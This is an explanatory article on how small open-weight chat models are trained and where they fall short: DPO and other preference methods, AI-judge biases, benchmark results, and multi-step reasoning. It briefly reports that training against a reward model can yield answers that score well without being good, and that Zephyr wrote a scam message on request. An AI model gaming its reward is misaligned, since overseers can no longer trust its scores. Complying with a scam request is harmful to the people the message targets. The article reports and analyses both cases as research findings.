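# Capability and robustness limits of small open-weight language models

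## What small open-weight chat models are and how they are trained

A small open-weight chat model is a language model of up to about 12 billion parameters whose developer has published its weights, so anyone can download, run and retrain it. Models of this size fit on a laptop, a phone or a single graphics card and cost little to run. A university group with some rented hardware can change a model's behavior in an afternoon. Since 2023 many groups have done so and published their results, along with notes on what their models do badly. The same few weaknesses recur in these notes: multi-step reasoning, arithmetic, factual accuracy, and safety when a user asks for something harmful.

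### Tokens, parameters and memory

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short strings such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. The developer fixes the vocabulary of tokens before training begins. Google's Gemma 4 family of open-weight models has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens and splits numbers into single digits, so 4817 becomes four tokens, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The program that runs the model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

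The parameters, or weights, are the numbers in that computation that training adjusts. They stay fixed in ordinary use after training. Anything a model recalls without documents or a search engine comes from these numbers.

A model's parameter count largely determines how much memory it needs. At the usual 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 12 billion parameters (12B) needs 24 GB. Google DeepMind gives this figure for the largest Gemma 4 model that still counts as small. Quantization reduces the memory needed by rounding each parameter to one of a few allowed values, which can be stored in four bits or fewer. The quantized 12B model needs 7.65 GB. The smaller E4B model shrinks from about 9 GB to 2.3 GB with a mix of two-bit and four-bit parameters. Rounding loses information, but Google DeepMind applies it during the training of its quantized versions and reports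 little loss of quality.

The E in E4B stands for "effective". The model has 8 billion parameters in total, but Google DeepMind counts only 4.5 billion as effective, leaving out large lookup tables attached to the layers. The 9 GB figure matches the effective count, and all 8 billion parameters would take about 16 GB at the same precision. Not all open-weight models are small. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters, which would take more than 3,000 GB at 16 bits.

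### The stages of training

Every chat model starts as a base model, the product of pre-training. The developer takes a vast body of text, mostly web pages and code, and adjusts the model's parameters so that at each position it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. This stage takes a lot of computation even for small models. Meta used about 82,000 GPU-hours to train the 7B version of its LLaMA base model, according to figures in LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which announced one of the first chat models that developers outside Meta built on LLaMA.

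A base model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from a very large one, Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. The model had learned the fact but had not learned to answer a question and stop.

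Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model that habit. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text now consists of example conversations. To train Vicuna, LMSYS used about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, and scored the model's predictions only on the chatbot's replies. Training cost around $300 for the 13B version and $140 for the 7B version. This method gives the model answers to imitate but doesn't mark any answers as ones to avoid.

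When the example answers come from a larger model, training on them is a form of distillation, and the student model picks up the teacher's quirks along with its skills. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) began with 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their model then tended to open its replies with "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car, so the researchers filtered the dialogues down to about 200,000.

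In preference training, a person or an AI judge compares two whole answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. In the older method, the developer first uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for quality. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chat model from moving too far from its starting point. This is necessary because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and enough training against it will produce answers that score well without being good. Lambert calls this problem over-optimization.

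Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, does not use a reward model. For each pair of answers, the training program computes the probability of each answer under the model being trained and under a frozen copy of the starting model. It then adjusts the parameters to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The model writes no new answers during training, which makes the method simple and fast. Because only the gap between the two answers counts, both can become less probable. In the training log in Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, the model card for Zephyr, the chosen answers in the held-out pairs ended up less probable than at the start, and the rejected answers fell further.

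Both methods train the model on judgments that one answer is better than another. Each judgment applies to a whole answer, which may run to hundreds of tokens, and does not identify which sentence or figure made the difference. If a judge prefers an answer for its clear layout and misses an arithmetic error, training makes the error more likely too. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capabilities.

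The newest stage of training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert and colleagues coined the name in their work on Tülu 3, an open model of late 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with its R1 model. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer against the known solution or runs the model's code against tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The reward doesn't depend on a judge's preferences or on the intermediate steps, so training can reinforce any steps that lead to right answers. Lambert reports that base models trained this way on mathematics problems learn to write out long reasoning traces and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. The method needs a checkable answer, so it suits arithmetic but not writing a letter of condolence. For R1, this training took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of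 what DeepSeek used to pre-train the base model.

### AI feedback and why open developers relied on it

In 2023 the companies with the best chat models were buying human comparisons in bulk. Open groups could not afford to, because the data required budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. Lambert estimates, though not at 2023 prices, that a human preference label costs from about $1 to more than $10 and a label from an AI judge costs less than one cent. At those rates, 64,000 comparisons would cost at least about $64,000 from people and under $640 from a model.

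UltraFeedback, the dataset that many open developers used, contains 64,000 prompts. Four different models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 rated the answers on criteria such as honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed the instruction. Tunstall and colleagues turned the ratings into pairs by taking the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picking the rejected one at random from the other three. They then tuned a 7B model on 16 A100 graphics cards, in runs that typically took two to four hours, without paying any human annotators. In *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues also used AI feedback, but with the older method of training a reward model, in this case on GPT-4's rankings of the answers.

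*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence of how well an AI judge can substitute for human ones. It trained a 13B reward model on its own data alone and tested it on four sets of comparisons made by people. The model picked the answer people preferred about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The paper calls this highly consistent with human preference, which is generous, even allowing for the fact that people disagree with each other about such pairs. The model still did better than the open reward models of the time. A more specific worry is that GPT-4 was weakest as a judge in the areas where small models needed the most correction. LMSYS had already noticed in March 2023 that GPT-4 did not judge coding and mathematics answers well.

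### The recurring benchmarks

Six tests come up again and again in the literature on these models.

- MT-Bench: 160 questions in eight areas, in pairs of an opening question and a follow-up, with GPT-4 rating each reply from 1 to 10.
- AlpacaEval: 805 single questions, mostly about helpfulness; GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of wins.
- MMLU: multiple-choice questions on 57 school, university and professional subjects, largely a test of knowledge.
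- GSM8K: grade-school mathematics problems in words, each taking several steps.
- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a yearly contest for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- GPQA: graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, hard to answer even with a search engine; "Diamond" is a subset of especially well-vetted questions.

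MT-Bench and AlpacaEval rely on a judge, while the other four benchmarks have answer keys. This difference matters a good deal for models trained on AI feedback. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) introduced MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the grader, so a model tuned on GPT-4's ratings was also graded by GPT-4. Tunstall and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study, since GPT-4 tends to favour models distilled from it and long answers that may be wrong.

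Even on tests with answer keys, scores from different tables are best not compared, because they can depend on how the questions are put to the model. Zephyr's model card reports 61.1 on MMLU and 12.7 on GSM8K. *Advancing Open-source Language Models with Mixed-Quality Data*, the model card of OpenChat, a rival 7B model, reports 39.8 and 5.1 for the same Zephyr weights, prompted differently. According to OpenChat's card, Zephyr often failed to follow instructions that came with worked examples, probably because its developers had tuned it only on chat.

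### Four weaknesses and two suspects

The developers acknowledged their models' weaknesses. LMSYS wrote that Vicuna was not good at reasoning or mathematics, might make inaccurate statements, and needed more work on safety. Vicuna's fine-tuning was supervised only, so these faults were present without any training on preference data. Tunstall and colleagues found Zephyr competitive with proprietary models in several categories of MT-Bench but much worse in mathematics and coding. OpenChat's developers list complex reasoning, arithmetic and programming as weaknesses, and warn that the model may invent information and answer unsafe questions.

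Zephyr, an early chat model, often complied with harmful requests that were asked plainly. When Tunstall and colleagues asked it for a scam text message, it wrote one and attached a disclaimer. They had left safety out of the project, and according to the model card, removing the safety-minded answers from the training data raised the MT-Bench score but made the model likely to produce problematic text on request. This problem is more basic than weakness against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get an answer that the model would refuse if asked plainly, because resistance to jailbreaks only matters once a developer has taught a model to refuse.

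A small chat model's benchmark scores appear to depend on its later training as well as its base model. OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr are both built on Mistral 7B and so have practically the same number of parameters, but in OpenChat's table the December 2023 version of OpenChat 3.5 scores 77.3 on GSM8K and Zephyr scores 5.1. Part of that gap comes from Zephyr's trouble with the test format, but OpenChat's training data also included several collections of mathematics problems, while Zephyr's developers had used general chat. OpenChat lists reasoning and arithmetic under "Foundation Model Limitations", which attributes the weakness to the base model, but these results suggest that the base model is not the only cause. Lambert describes a similar case, OLMoE, a small open model whose average over a set of popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid the later stages of training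 and left most of the pre-training unchanged.

Size also matters. The Gemma 4 models went through broadly the same training, and Google DeepMind reports that on AIME and GPQA the 12B model scores higher than E4B, which scores higher than the smaller E2B. Each of the four weaknesses could therefore come from size, training or both, and the cause need not be the same for all four. A developer can fix a weakness caused by training without making the model larger, using another training run and the right data. A weakness caused by size requires more parameters or external help, such as a calculator or a search engine.

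## What preference training teaches and what it leaves unchanged

A preference pair records which of two answers a judge preferred, but not why. Over thousands of pairs, the model learns whatever traits the preferred answers tend to share. Training rewards correctness only to the extent that the judge notices errors and counts them against an answer.

*Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2026) gives an example from school arithmetic. John buys four notebooks at 3 dollars each, gets 10% off the total and pays with a 20-dollar bill. The chosen solution gives the correct change, 9.20 dollars. The rejected solution calculates the discount per notebook, adds up the discounts and gets the correct price of 10.80 dollars, but then subtracts the original price of 12 dollars from 20 and gets 8. Four of its five steps are right, but the pair marks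 the whole solution as worse.

*A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outcome-based feedback, which is given on a finished answer, from process-based feedback, which is given on the steps leading to it. Ordinary preference pairs are outcome-based, and when the judge rates general quality, even the outcome is loosely defined.

### The DPO objective

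*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives DPO from the older method, which uses a separate reward model. That method assumes that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two answers. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference in rewards into a probability, which is 50% when the rewards are equal. The developer then looks for the model with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

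This problem has an exact solution on paper. Take the starting model's probability for each possible answer, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around. If a model is the best one for some reward, its reward for an answer equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable it makes that answer than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels in any comparison of two answers to the same prompt. The developer can therefore skip the reward model and train the chat model on the pairs directly, by minimizing

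$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where } \Delta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser).
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over it.
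- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ under the model in training, whose parameters are $\theta$. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model.
- $\Delta(y)$ is the amount by which the log-probability of answer $y$ has changed since the start of training.
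- $\beta$ is a positive constant. A higher value holds the model closer to the reference.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the value used for Zephyr, and training has lowered the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 12. Then $\beta\,\Delta(y_w)$ is 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 and $\beta\,\Delta(y_l)$ is 0.1 × (−12) = −1.2. The margin between them is 1.0, $\sigma(1.0)$ is 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. Before training, the model and its frozen copy were identical, so the margin was 0 and the loss was −log 0.5 = 0.693. The loss has fallen by more than half, even though the chosen answer is now only $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135, times as likely as before.

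The loss would be the same 0.313 if the chosen answer had gained 5 and the rejected one had lost 5, because the loss depends only on the gap between them, which is 10. When both answers become less likely, the lost probability goes to other answers, which no judge has compared.

Each training update pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The push is stronger for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Its weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 once the margin reaches 1.0. But both answers depend on the same parameters, so pushing down the probability of the rejected answer can also lower that of the chosen one.

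A small drop in the chosen answer's log-probability can be harmless. If the answer has 400 tokens, a drop of 2 makes each token only about 0.5% less likely on average. Zephyr's chat scores rose even though the chosen answers became less probable. A drop can do more harm in mathematics, where one wrong digit spoils a solution.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found another mismatch between the training objective and how models generate text. A model generates answers according to their probability, while DPO scores each answer by how much its probability has changed since the start of training. After DPO, the chosen answer was more probable per token than the rejected one in only about half of their training pairs. Their alternative needs no reference model. It uses the average log-probability per token as the reward and requires the chosen answer to score higher by a set margin. Like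 DPO, it depends on the difference between the two answers' scores, so both answers can still become less likely.

### Two chat models of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. Developers of small chat models then used preference training to improve general helpfulness, with data suited to that goal.

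The largest source of prompts that *UltraFeedback* lists is ShareGPT, a site where users posted their ChatGPT conversations, which supplied 20,000. Another 20,000 came from two sets of general instructions and dialogues. Only 3,000 prompts, under 5% of the total, came from a subset devoted to step-by-step reasoning, although some of the others must have involved mathematics too. Four models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, and GPT-4 rated the 255,864 answers on criteria that included truthfulness, according to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025). Because Zephyr's developers averaged the ratings, a high mark for helpfulness could offset a low one for truthfulness.

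Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, ahead of the 6.86 scored by Llama-2-70B-chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had tuned on human feedback. It trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 7.94, and GPT-4, at 8.99. Tunstall and colleagues also trained several versions of Zephyr to see which training stage mattered. The model scored 6.64 with supervised fine-tuning alone, and one pass of DPO over the pairs raised this to 7.00. When they instead fine-tuned it on just the top-rated UltraFeedback answers, the score fell to 6.19. The model therefore learned something from comparing better answers with worse ones that it did not learn from imitating the better ones. On AlpacaEval, DPO raised the score from 85.65% to 86.07%, a gain that the researchers describe as large but that is well within the margin of error.

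Size still gave an advantage on tests with answer keys. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 69.8 on MMLU to Zephyr's 61.4 in Tunstall and colleagues' table, and 63 to 61.4 in Zhu and colleagues' table for Starling. Zephyr remained much worse than the proprietary models in mathematics and coding.

A sample conversation in the Zephyr paper shows both improvement and remaining error after DPO. Tunstall and colleagues chose it to show the model's ability with mathematical instructions. A startup invests 8,000 dollars in software in its first year and half as much in its second. Before DPO, the model gave the total as 16,000 dollars. After DPO, it laid out the steps and correctly reached 12,000. Asked how much the startup would invest in a third year if it halved the amount again, it correctly said 2,000. It then gave an unrequested three-year total of 12,000 dollars, although the three amounts it listed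 add up to 14,000.

Starling-7B was trained from OpenChat 3.5, already a strong chat model, using a reward model instead of DPO. Its dataset, Nectar, has 183,000 prompts with seven answers each, from models including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. Ranking seven answers gives 21 pairs, or about 3.8 million comparisons across the dataset. The researchers had to work around GPT-4's tendency to favor the answers it saw first and second, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. Zhu and colleagues used advantage-induced policy alignment for the reinforcement learning stage.

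| Benchmark | OpenChat 3.5 | Starling-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (1–10) | 7.81 | 8.09 |
| AlpacaEval (% wins) | 88.51 | 91.99 |
| MMLU (% correct) | 64.3 | 63.9 |

GPT-4 gave both of the scores that rose, and its rankings had also supplied the training signal. The score based on an answer key fell slightly. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged in their announcement, quoted by The Decoder, that the training "primarily enhances the style of the responses", especially in helpfulness and safety. They found that knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed the same or got slightly worse. The model still had trouble with reasoning and still made things up, and nobody had trained it specifically against jailbreaks.

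Starling did not use DPO, so a flaw in DPO's loss cannot explain why Starling's knowledge and mathematics did not improve. The simpler explanation is that general chat comparisons contain little that would improve a model's knowledge or mathematics.

### What judges reward

A judge who cannot easily check an answer has to go by how it reads. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed how misleading this can be in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers to all kinds of requests. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

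Both base models scored lower after imitation training on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The 7B model fell from 17 to 10 and the 13B model from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT used a list, the untuned model also used one 13% of the time and the most heavily trained model 81% of the time, close to the 83% rate at which ChatGPT repeated the list format when asked the same question twice. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, whether or not the model could answer correctly. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine learning technique with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

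Gudibande and colleagues tested supervised imitation, not preference training, and noted that feedback from the stronger model might work better. Their result still matters for preference data because GPT-4, as a judge, showed the same pattern as the crowd workers. Preference data from such judges will favor confident, well-organized answers even when they are wrong. Lu and colleagues list other biases that researchers have found in AI judges, including a preference for their own answers and sensitivity to superficial formatting. They also cite evidence that general-purpose judges often accept faulty mathematical solutions.

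Length is the easiest of these biases to measure. AlpacaEval 2, a later version of the benchmark, reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the advantage of long answers. Meng and colleagues used it to check whether their gains came from wordiness. DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8B chat model, from 26.0% to 40.3%. The model's answers became slightly shorter on average, so length can't explain the gain.

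Correcting for length leaves the other biases in place. A 9B Gemma 2 model tuned with SimPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 72.4%, compared with 55.0% for a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on a benchmark where GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, the same training moved the 9B model from 36th place to 25th. People also preferred the tuned model, but by a much smaller margin than the automatic judge's scores suggested.

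### What chat preferences did to GSM8K scores

The SimPO paper also gives the clearest comparison of how preference training affected mathematical performance in models of that generation. Meng and colleagues applied nine training methods to four starting models. Two were base models that they had given supervised fine-tuning on chat data, and two were finished chat models from Mistral and Meta. All the prompts came from UltraFeedback. Each finished chat model wrote five new answers to each prompt, and a ranking model called PairRM picked the best and worst to form a pair.

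The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K for five of the methods. KTO learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. CPO and ORPO compare answers in pairs but add a supervised loss term that rewards the model for making the chosen answer itself more probable.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | KTO | CPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 38.5 | 33.1 | 42.2 |
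| Mistral 7B Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 38.7 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 39.0 | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 57.0 | 67.4 | 64.6 |

The worst DPO result is for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (bottom row), which lost 19 points on grade-school mathematics in the same training that raised its AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 14 points. A developer who checked only the chat benchmark would have seen a much better model. MMLU scores hardly changed. The largest change from DPO in any of the four models was a fall of 1.6 points.

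Each row uses the same prompts and starting model, so the large differences between columns come mainly from the training method and its settings. The fine-tuned Mistral base model gained 14 points with ORPO and lost 6 with DPO. Mathematics scores can therefore improve substantially after training on chat preferences.

The supervised term seems to help. CPO, ORPO and SLiC-HF all include it, and none lost more than about 4 points. This fits the worked example above, since the term counteracts any fall in the chosen answer's probability. But it doesn't fully explain the results, because KTO gained 10 points on the fine-tuned Mistral model without such a term, and RRHF fell from 28.1 to 4.8 on the same model despite having one.

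Meng and colleagues cite earlier work that suggests why mathematics is especially vulnerable. Changing "2 + 2 = 4" to "2 + 2 = 5" makes a right answer wrong with a single token, and a loss that only widens the gap between two such answers may not make the right one more likely. They also mention the choice of data, the training settings and a possible mismatch in the chat format as potential causes of the drops. A mismatch could matter a good deal because they ran GSM8K with five worked examples in the prompt, a format Zephyr had already had trouble with.

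DPO improved three of the four models on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and raised the fine-tuned Mistral base model's score from 40.4 to 53.1. But the prompts in *UltraFeedback* included all the TruthfulQA questions. Unless these were removed before training, part of the improvement may come from training on the test questions.

### Pairs made from right and wrong solutions

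If the problem is what chat judges reward, the obvious remedy is to choose the preferred answer by correctness instead. This is easy for mathematics. Researchers can have a model write several solutions to a problem, check the final answers, and pair a correct solution with an incorrect one.

Plain DPO on whole solutions has had mixed results. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared it with methods that treat steps separately, using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters already trained on mathematics. Plain DPO lowered the GSM8K scores of three of them.

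| Starting model | Before | Plain DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 | 70.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 78.5 | 62.3 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 86.4 | 87.3 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 88.3 | 27.3 | 89.3 |

On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the same three models lost between 3.4 and 33.9 points under plain DPO, while the DeepSeekMath model stayed level. The Qwen2 model's collapse looks more like a failed training run than a typical effect of DPO, which Xu and colleagues describe as unstable. Excluding Qwen2, two of the remaining three models still got worse at the task they were being trained to do.

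The notebook problem illustrates a possible reason. Its two solutions begin with the same step, where DPO's opposing updates cancel exactly. The solutions then differ, and although the rejected one's next three steps are correct, training lowers their probability along with that of the faulty last step. An earlier method, Step-DPO, avoids this by finding the first wrong step, usually with GPT-4's help, and training only on that step and a correct replacement. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Step-DPO raised GSM8K scores by 0.1 to 1.9 points but lowered one model's score on MATH.

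Full-Step-DPO instead gives every step its own weight. Xu and colleagues had a model write 32 solutions to each training problem, then labeled every step in a solution as good if the final answer was right and bad if it was wrong. These labels are crude, since a wrong solution can contain good steps, but a second model trained on many of them learned to estimate which kinds of step tend to lead to right answers. Its scores set the weights, so no person or larger model has to mark the steps. Training most strongly reinforces the highest-scoring steps in chosen solutions and most strongly discourages the lowest-scoring steps in rejected ones.

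All four models improved on GSM8K and MATH, by 1.0 to 3.7 points. They also gained 0.5 to 4.7 points on translated problems from China's 2023 university entrance exam, which the training set did not cover. Full-Step-DPO changed both the selection of pairs and the loss, so these figures don't show how much each contributed.

Lu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the data. They used three 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and kept the number of training steps and the other settings fixed. In one condition, they drew pairs at random and chose the preferred solution by its final answer alone. In the other, they used hard negatives, which are wrong solutions that look convincing and are mostly sound, like the one in the notebook problem. A checking program compared each solution with a reference, tested its calculations and used a small language model to flag contradictions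 between steps. This filtering reduced about 600,000 solutions to roughly 10,000 pairs.

Preference training on random pairs raised GSM8K scores by 0.6 to 0.8 points and lowered MATH scores by 0.8 to 1.1. Training on pairs with hard negatives raised both, by 2.3 to 3.8 points on GSM8K and 1.5 to 1.9 on MATH. These figures are averages over several training runs, and the pattern held for all three models. The researchers think random pairs are noisier on difficult problems, where a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning or fail because of one slip in a sound argument. The hard-negative pairs were also weighted individually in the loss, so the choice of pairs may not explain the whole difference.

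These results show that preference pairs that reliably separate good reasoning from bad improve reasoning, even in a model of 1.5 billion parameters and even with DPO. Zephyr and Starling therefore don't establish that preference training can only improve style. Gudibande and colleagues had found something similar for supervised imitation. When they trained their 7B model on 6,000 factual questions and answers from ChatGPT instead of general conversations, its Natural Questions score rose from 17 to 22.

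The gains from correctness pairs are small compared with those supervised fine-tuning can produce. Before any preference training, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the general-purpose 1.5B chat model on about 395,000 problems with worked solutions, which raised its MATH score from 55.3 to 65.2. The hard-negative pairs then added 1.9 points, using about one-fortieth as many examples.

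## Multi-step reasoning in small models

Multi-step reasoning means reaching an answer through a series of intermediate conclusions, with later ones depending on earlier ones. It differs from recall, which retrieves a stored fact, and from calculation, which applies a fixed procedure to given numbers. For example, to work out how old the Eiffel Tower was when Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon, a model has to recall two dates, 1889 and 1969, and subtract one from the other to get 80. The reasoning consists of determining that the question requires those two dates and a subtraction.

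Benchmarks differ in how much they test a model's ability to set up the steps, recall knowledge and do arithmetic. GSM8K problems need only everyday knowledge and simple arithmetic, so they mostly test whether a model can set up the steps. GPQA questions also need specialist knowledge. A wrong final answer on either test doesn't show which ability failed, because a model can set up the steps correctly and still get a digit wrong.

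### The compounding argument

A common explanation for why small models struggle with long problems is that errors compound. If a solution takes $n$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, the chance of getting them all right is $p^n$.

| Chance of getting a step right | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 82% |

A gap of four percentage points in accuracy per step becomes a gap of 46 points over 20 steps. If this is right, being slightly less reliable at each step is enough to make a small model fail at long problems.

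The calculation rests on four premises:

- Every step has the same chance of being right.
- Errors are independent, so a mistake in one step doesn't make a mistake in another more likely.
- Any wrong step spoils the final answer.
- The model never goes back to repair a step.

The first two premises fail when some problems are much harder for a model than others. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of the problems and 90% of the steps right on the other half, for an average of 95%. Over 20 steps, it solves all of the easy half and 12% of the hard half, or 56% overall. A model with 95% accuracy per step on every problem would solve only 36%.

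Real failures cluster on particular problems. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, tested the 8B model of Alibaba's Qwen3 family on hard problems from six benchmarks. A single attempt succeeded 15.3% of the time, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 34.2% of the problems. If the chance of success had been 15.3% on every attempt at every problem, eight attempts would have solved about 74% of the problems, but the model kept failing on the same ones. One average success rate can therefore be misleading, although these figures describe whole attempts rather than single steps.

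The other two premises no longer hold when a model checks its work. If a model gets 95% of steps right and then finds and repairs four out of five of its errors, its effective accuracy is 99% per step, which would raise its success rate over 20 steps from 36% to 82%. But the model can also miss an error or replace a correct step with a wrong one.

Reasoning models often interrupt their reasoning with words like "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". Lee and colleagues tested whether these words help by taking reasoning traces from eight models and having each model continue from the same point in two ways, once after such a word and once with all such words banned. Small models also used these words often, but the words raised the chance of a correct answer much more in larger models. Small models are closer than large ones to the formula $p^n$, which describes a model that never recovers from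 an error.

### Learning from long traces and strong teachers

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that distillation from a large model's long solutions, which include checks and changes of direction, can work worse for small models than training on simpler solutions. They call this the small model learnability gap and place it at 3 billion parameters and below. The gap may limit the use of distillation to teach small models to check their work.

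The researchers fine-tuned ten chat models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5B to 70B parameters, on solutions to 7,500 problems from the MATH training set. For the first comparison, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long traces that try several approaches and backtrack, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short, direct solutions. For the second, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the large teacher and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct the small one. The researchers kept only problems that both teachers in a comparison had solved, so the students never trained on wrong answers. The table gives each student's average score on five mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and AIME 2024.

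| Student model | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
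| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

All five student models with 3B parameters or fewer did better with short reasoning traces, and all five larger ones did better with long traces. Only the three students with 1.5B parameters or fewer did better with a small teacher, while both 3B models did slightly better with the large teacher.

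Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. AIME has 30 problems a year, and each model gave one answer to each. The 3B Qwen model solved three after training on short traces and one after training on long traces. That two-problem difference accounts for 1.3 of the 3.1 points between its averages. The gaps for the 0.5B and 1.5B models are larger and less likely to be noise.

The gap may arise partly because small models learn the habit of reconsidering but not the ability to do it well. In an example from the study, the model trained on long traces kept repeating the same reasoning without stopping, while the model trained on short traces stopped at a wrong answer. The tokens whose ranking changed most in training were stylistic, such as "wait" and "But". Models trained to imitate ChatGPT in 2023 had similarly picked up its style but not its knowledge.

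A 1.5B Qwen model specialized in mathematics had a much smaller gap on long traces than the general 1.5B model, so size doesn't fully explain the gap. Li and colleagues suspect that small models often lack the mathematical knowledge to follow a sophisticated solution.

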